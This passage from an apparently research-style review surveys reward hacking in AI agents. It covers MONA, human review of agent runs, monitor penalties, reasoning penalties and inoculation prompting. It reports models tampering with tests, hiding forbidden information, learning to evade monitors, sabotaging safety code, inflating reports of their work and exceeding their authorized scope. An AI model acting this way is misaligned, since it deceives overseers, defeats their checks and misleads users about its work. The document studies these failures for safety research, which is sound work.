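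Simulated users may be easier to please than real ones, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over up to ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse, perhaps because the training was unstable. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom co-led this study, write that production systems have since shown that optimizing for user feedback can produce misleading behaviour. They are more doubtful that this happens with feedback from paid annotators, whom a model usually knows nothing about.

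### Rating each step for its foreseeable merit

One way to avoid a single verdict on a whole run is to have an overseer judge each step separately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this idea to prevent exploits that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximize the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains it to maximize only

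r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The approval term r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the run turns out, and training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

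In the invented test suite, reading the grading script raises the agent's average proxy score from 0.64 to 0.84. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits this gain of 0.20 to the step that opened the script, so the agent learns to open it. With MONA, opening the script earns only the overseer's approval, which the overseer can withhold if they see no good reason for it. But once the script is in context, code that recognises the test inputs earns 1.0 immediately, compared with 0.6 for an honest partial repair. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to write such code, because the exploit now takes only one step.

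Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, for example ones that all expected the same output, and then trivial code that passed them. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents received the same feedback on each step, so the difference came from whether later reward counted towards earlier steps. (The researchers had first prompted the model to write bad programs, because it was already too good at the task for training to show much improvement.)

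In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's performance fell sharply but the MONA agent's hardly changed. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the concealment, because the agent still conveyed nationality through tone in an experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

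The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference between ordinary training and MONA.

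The approval must not depend on what happens later. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent learned to influence that copy through tone, and the gaming returned. An overseer who approves steps because similar runs ended with high scores could bring the gaming back in the same way.

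This protection also stops the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until they saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

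MONA also acts only through training. Farquhar and colleagues note that it removes an incentive to learn multi-step exploits, but a model might still pursue them for other reasons. An agent that works out such an exploit during a task could carry it out even if training never rewarded anything like it.

### Reviewing a run before anyone relies on it

A reviewer who rejects a gamed result prevents its use, whether the agent learned the exploit in training or found it during the run. Reviewing finished work before accepting it can keep bad code out of a product, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Reviewing actions during the run can stop the email but takes more attention. Approving 200 commands at one minute each would take over three hours, so a practical system might ask for approval only before irreversible actions.

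The best evidence on how people judge agents' finished work comes from software. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automated tests with the judgements of maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. After adjusting for inconsistent decisions, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores.

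The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that something is seriously wrong. Many rejections concerned style or project standards, and others concerned code that broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Only failure to fix the reported problem resembles gaming, and METR didn't count deliberate exploits. The gap shows how much tests can miss, but not how often agents cheat or how often people catch them. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) reviewed agents' code by hand for incorrect logic and for faults such as missing tests and poor documentation. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that code that passed every test very rarely passed this review.

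*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) directly measures how often reviewers detect exploits. Agents had permission to game research tasks and did so successfully in 505 of 677 attempts. A review panel that saw only the submitted work cleared 33 of the 505, or 6.5 percent. The panel was most likely to catch the exploits that earned the highest scores. It caught every exploit in tasks such as anomaly detection, where an exploit had to leave a trace that reviewers could inspect.

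This is encouraging, but the true rate of missed exploits may be higher. The count includes only exploits that a panel confirmed, so it omits any that nobody recognised. Because the agents had permission to game, they may also have had less reason to hide what they were doing than agents in ordinary use.

Even a modest false-approval rate matters when gaming is common. In the invented test suite, 60 of every 100 attempts are gamed once the agent has read the grading script. A reviewer who approves all the honest attempts and 6.5 percent of the gamed ones would accept about 44 attempts, 4 of them gamed. If the reviewer instead approved 47.9 percent of the gamed attempts, the rate Wen and colleagues measured for wrong programs after training, the reviewer would accept about 69 attempts, 29 of them gamed.

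People can recognise gaming fairly consistently when they have a short transcript and know what to look for. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently checked generated transcripts for exploits and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the transcripts averaged only about 26 messages, and the exercise was meant to validate a dataset, not to measure how many exploits people miss.

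For longer runs, a model can help decide what people should read. The audit in *SWE-Marathon* used a model to help score each of 1,300 runs for suspicion, from 0 to 1. A score near 0.3 marks the first action that resembles an exploit, such as probing the grader, and a score of 0.85 or more means that the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass. A reviewer with limited time could read the highest-scoring runs first, but would then probably miss any exploit that the model missed.

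The two judge models that Prasad and colleagues used agreed on 87 to 98 percent of runs, depending on the agent, but this is little reassurance because they could share a blind spot. As of October 2026, no published study appears to report how often people working at normal speed catch gaming in long agent runs.

### When people catch an unfamiliar exploit

A human reviewer can judge the work against its purpose without a list of known exploits. Someone who wants a working program can reject code that merely recognises the test inputs, even if no model has done this before. A reward model has less information to use, because the comparisons it was trained on may never have included the exploit.

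Whether a reviewer catches an exploit depends more on what the reviewer can see than on whether the exploit is new. The simulated users in the booking experiment couldn't detect the false claims, but anyone with access to the tool's error messages could have. In Thaman's study, a reviewer who read only the report with invented accuracy figures would find nothing wrong, while one who tried to run the empty model file would discover the problem immediately. Independent checks like this work against many exploits because they test the result rather than the method.

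When an agent gets a correct result improperly, as when o3 copied identifiers from the grader's file, a rater needs the transcript to catch it. Some gaming doesn't show in any single transcript. For example, a customer service agent may have an innocent reason not to send a rating form to one angry customer, so a rater can tell whether it is avoiding bad ratings only by comparing how it treats angry and friendly customers.

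Repeated review can also create a feedback loop, in which the reviewer explains each rejection and the agent tries again. The agent may fix the fault, or it may learn what the reviewer checks. The college essay experiment used a language model as the judge, but it suggests that someone who hasn't seen the earlier drafts should check the final version.

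## Whether penalizing gaming in training produces restraint in new situations

A developer who can't close every loophole in a training environment can penalize gaming instead. A monitor checks each attempt, and the training algorithm lowers the reward for any attempt the monitor flags. The penalty stops when training ends, so any restraint it produces at run time must come from what the model learned.

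The model could learn to avoid all gaming or only the gaming that the monitor detects. Both behaviors receive the same reward on exploits that the monitor always catches, but the second receives more when the monitor misses an exploit, because undetected gaming keeps its full reward.

Researchers could tell the two apart by freezing the weights and planting exploits in new tasks, including some exploits that the training monitor would flag and some that it would miss. The table shows hypothetical exploit rates for three copies of one model.

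| Copy of the model | Exploits the monitor would flag (%) | Exploits the monitor would miss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a penalty | 60 | 60 |
| Learned to avoid gaming | 5 | 5 |
| Learned to avoid detection | 5 | 60 |

The two penalized copies differ only in the last column, and the training monitor can't provide the data for that column. The researchers would have to count exploits another way, for example by logging each use of a planted file, as Roth and colleagues did.

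IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models produced answers and reported whether those answers were correct. An audit sometimes checked the reports. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim success whether or not their answers were correct.

The novelty of the test situation also matters. Researchers can test a penalized model on new problems with the same loophole, on new loopholes, or on new kinds of task. Most of the evidence concerns new problems with the same loophole, but when an agent works out an exploit during a task, the loophole is often new.

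### New problems with the same loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments with loopholes. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that tested its program. In the medical chat environment, it earned half credit for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's guess. In the third, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by adding false claims.

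Each experiment used ten random seeds. All training included a KL penalty, but without a monitor, every run in the coding environment still ended in gaming.

The researchers then monitored the models with either a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) or a judge (a larger language model that reads its answers). Simply subtracting a penalty for each flagged answer left most of the coding models still gaming. When they closed the loophole and tested the models on new problems, those trained with the judge did slightly better than before training, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse.

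Under the coding rewards, an answer that passes the tests earns 3.5 points, an ordinary failure earns 0.5, and the penalty subtracts 3 from any answer the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 90 percent of gamed answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones, gaming earns 0.8 points on average, while honest work earns about 1.25 for a model that solves 35 percent of the problems. With the same false-alarm rate, gaming earns more on average once the monitor catches less than 75 percent of gamed answers.

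Real monitors became less accurate because the models learned to avoid detection. In three of the training runs with a judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges that played no part in the training fell by 30 to 34 percent. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that started out equally or more accurate, because the simulated monitors' mistakes were random and the model had no pattern to learn.

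This is direct evidence that a penalty can teach a model to avoid detection. The model doesn't have to intend to fool the monitor for this to happen. Repeated practice at gaming may also change how a model represents gaming internally, and a probe trained on the old representation would then miss the gaming.

Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed more gaming but also put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. With the strongest setting, the model degenerated in 40 percent of training runs until it gave only wrong answers.

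A better design lowered the threshold for flagging answers, used easier problems, and either switched to a more capable judge or discarded the answers the probe flagged instead of penalizing them. In medical chat, this reduced gaming by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge eliminated the gaming that training had produced, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

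The researchers conclude that no method fully removed gaming without reducing performance. The improved judge in medical chat appears to be an exception, since they report no loss there, but the gaming in that setting was less drastic than replacing the tests.

### Easier problems and earlier results

Making the problems easier reduced gaming even without a monitor. At the start of training, the model solved 20 percent of the hard coding problems and 49 percent of the easy ones. All the unmonitored models trained on the hard set learned to game, compared with 60 percent of those trained on the easy set. Training twice as long on the easy set changed little, so the easier problems probably didn't just delay the gaming.

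The same reward arithmetic may explain this. With the 90 percent monitor, a model that solves 20 percent of the problems earns 0.8 points from honest work, no more than from gaming. A model that solves 49 percent earns 1.67 points from honest work, about twice as much. This fits the higher exploit rates that Thaman found on harder task variants, though those models were no longer in training.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier paper from the same project, reported more favorable results. Its best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in gaming. Preliminary tests on the coding task used only three seeds and 200 training steps per condition, while later tests used ten seeds and 400 steps. The most successful penalty also relied on a probe trained on examples of the exploits.

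The later results partly match the earlier ones. A probe trained on examples of the same exploit again suppressed gaming, even with new seeds, though in those runs the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. A developer can build such a probe only after seeing the exploit, so the favourable results provide little evidence about loopholes that nobody has found.

Penalties can also be added during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that detects new kinds of gaming as they appear and penalizes them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this method allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same behaviours did not prevent gaming. But the method can add a penalty only after the model has started to game,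 and nobody updates the penalties at run time.

### Penalties on reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch a plan to game the task even when the model's answer wouldn't reveal it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested penalizing such plans during training. They used coding tasks in which an OpenAI reasoning model could tamper with its tests.

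As *Countdown-Code* summarizes the result, the model gamed openly at first, but under stronger pressure it hid its intent and still gamed at a high rate. The penalty taught the model to avoid what the monitor could see, and made its reasoning less useful for detecting gaming later. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even though this means accepting some undesirable reasoning.

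Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not fully prevent the model from learning to obscure it. According to Wong and colleagues, later work suggests that penalizing outputs alone can also have this effect. Their models answered without written reasoning, so their experiments provide no evidence on this.

### New loopholes

*Countdown-Code* tested whether the effect of a penalty carried over to a different exploit. The model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, its solution and the test, and can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that every answer passes.

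Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2 percent of them. After further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in over 96 percent of its attempts.

In the penalty experiments, an honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0 and a gamed attempt earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. At the largest penalty, gaming still earned more than failing, but honest attempts earned a higher average reward than gaming once the model could solve more than a quarter of the puzzles. Gaming fell below 20 percent while honest performance kept improving.

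The researchers then gave the penalized Qwen model ordinary programming problems from two benchmarks. The exploit rate is the share of gamed solutions among those that passed the visible tests.

| Benchmark | Trained without a penalty | Trained with the largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 0.14 | 0.03 |

This is the most encouraging result for penalties, because the exploit on the benchmarks differed from the one in training. On the benchmarks, the models wrote the expected answers into their code, whereas the training penalty was for changing the puzzle or its test. Comparing files was enough to catch that tampering, but it wouldn't catch a program that recognises its test inputs. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring the last column of the invented table, and it suggests that the models learned something broader than how to avoid the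 detector.

However, before this training, the same model's exploit rate on HumanEval was only 0.03. Training without a penalty raised it by 0.35. The largest penalty removed about two-thirds of that increase, which still left the model gaming five times as often as it had originally. The penalty seems to have limited the spread of gaming learned in training without making the model more restrained than it was before.

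The evidence also comes from one model, and all the tasks involve code. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, classified solutions as gamed or not, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked even better in the puzzle environment. Gaming stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. A developer who can check the training examples once may therefore do better to remove the cheating ones than to penalize gaming later.

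Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) asked in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* whether training away mild gaming would also remove more serious gaming. They trained models on the milder exploits in the series of tasks that McKee-Reid and colleagues later reused. The models then rewrote their own reward code a small share of the time, though they had never been trained to do so.

Retraining the models not to game the early tasks reduced this tampering, a more serious exploit, but did not eliminate it. The tampering was already rare before the retraining, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much restraint carried over.

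IBM Research reports that models that had learned one exploit often succeeded at others and discovered new ones faster. If training penalizes gaming after a model has learned it, the penalty may therefore have to counter a general skill at finding exploits as well as the particular exploits the model has used.

### New kinds of task

Models that learn to game a grader can also start to misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with grading. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught models about possible exploits and then trained them in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real training. Models that learned to game these environments later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety-related code, and behaved well in some settings only to hide their aims.

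Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made a model behave well in chat, but its misconduct persisted in agent tasks. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the model from learning to game. A penalty that stops gaming early enough could therefore have benefits well beyond the penalized exploit. But testing for restraint only in conversations like those used to teach it could miss misconduct that persists elsewhere.

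In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments that were easier to control. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. They then asked questions unrelated to code, with and without a request to format the answer as a Python string.

When asked in the usual way, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of its fine-tuning data. With the formatting request, the rate rose to 25.0 percent, and GPT-4.1 reached 43.3 percent under the same conditions. Coding cues could also still make a model misbehave after it was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations.

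These experiments are indirect evidence about penalties, because they added good examples instead of penalizing bad ones, and because writing insecure code isn't the same as gaming a test. But a coding agent's context is full of files, tests and code templates like those in its training environments. If a gaming habit persists only when such cues are present, they will be present when the habit can do harm.

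### Changing what the model infers from reward

When training rewards a gamed answer to an ordinary request, the model becomes more likely to give gamed answers to ordinary requests in general. Inoculation prompting keeps the same reward but changes the training prompt to explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour. The model can then learn to associate gaming with that instruction rather than with ordinary requests, and the developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

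In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on solutions that all gamed a visible test. They tried four instructions in the training prompt, including one that told the model to write code that worked only on the test provided. With two of the four, the model later solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come only from changing the prompt between training and use.

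A simplified case with two options may explain why it works. Fine-tuning on a gamed example pushes the model towards gaming in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its existing probability of gaming. Suppose a model would game 10 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90 percent when instructed to. The push is 0.9 under the ordinary prompt but only 0.1 under the instruction, so the model has less to learn about how it should behave in general.

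In most of the experiments, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But Qwen-2-7B did not game under any of the instructions before training, and some of them still protected it, so the simple model must be incomplete. It also applies only to fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to game makes gamed attempts more common, which can offset the smaller effect each attempt has on the model being trained.

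*Countdown-Code* tried inoculation with reinforcement learning. Models gamed in nearly every attempt while the instruction was present and almost never after it was removed. However, honest performance fell early in training and recovered only partly, while a reward penalty preserved it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead used inoculation to stop gaming from spreading to other misconduct. Describing gaming as acceptable during training largely prevented that spread, although the model still learned to game.

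In recontextualization, a model generates answers under a prompt that discourages gaming, then trains on them as though the prompt had permitted it. Inoculation fills training with gamed attempts, but recontextualization starts with mostly honest ones and teaches the model to give them even when it has permission to game. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, report that the method reduced gaming in several settings, including code written for incorrect tests. Repeatedly training on answers that don't match their prompts could weaken the model's ability to follow instructions.

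### When the inoculation fails

Inoculation has the same limitation as hardening, since the developer must know the unwanted behaviour in advance. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Wording can also matter a great deal. On a flattery task, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

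The original instruction can also trigger misconduct later. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts worded like the instruction brought misconduct back, even when they were harmless or meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, made this less common but did not eliminate it.

This could easily happen by accident with a coding agent. One instruction that Wichers and colleagues used in training says the code will be judged on whether it makes the test pass. A user in a hurry might write something very similar without wanting a gamed solution.

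*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to remove such triggers by training the model to give its ordinary answers even when the instruction returns. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculates the model earlier, before the fine-tuning that teaches bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on risky advice then produced misaligned answers 21 percent of the time on similar questions, versus 49 percent without the early stage, and 17 versus 41 percent on less similar questions. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

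Telling a model that gaming is compatible with good behaviour doesn't seem to be enough to keep gaming from causing wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents with this message before teaching them to game 103 coding problems, and the documents did not prevent the misalignment. How gaming affects a model's wider behaviour seems to depend more on the situation in which the model earns the reward than on general statements it was trained on beforehand.

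### Evidence from recent commercial models

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, also record gaming. For example, Wong and colleagues cite the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which describes using test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks. An exploit rate in a system card can show whether a model games less than its predecessor, but not that a penalty was responsible, because successive models also differ in their data, size and training environments.

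Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that newer models aren't always more restrained. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute tested OpenAI's models in simulated hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized software supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.5 never did so.

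Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway. The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that the exercises were simulated, so the figures are a poor guide to how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. The exercises still show that a model can recognise a limit and ignore it, as the agents in Prasad and colleagues' experiments did when they named a shortcut and then took it.

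In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the new model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse on two unnamed safety evaluations.

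Neither fault is necessarily gaming, and OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a training penalty had failed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before it finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within scope. This suggests a general difficulty with penalties, because training that penalizes giving up rewards an agent for getting past obstacles, and the agent may come to treat a user's restriction as one more obstacle.
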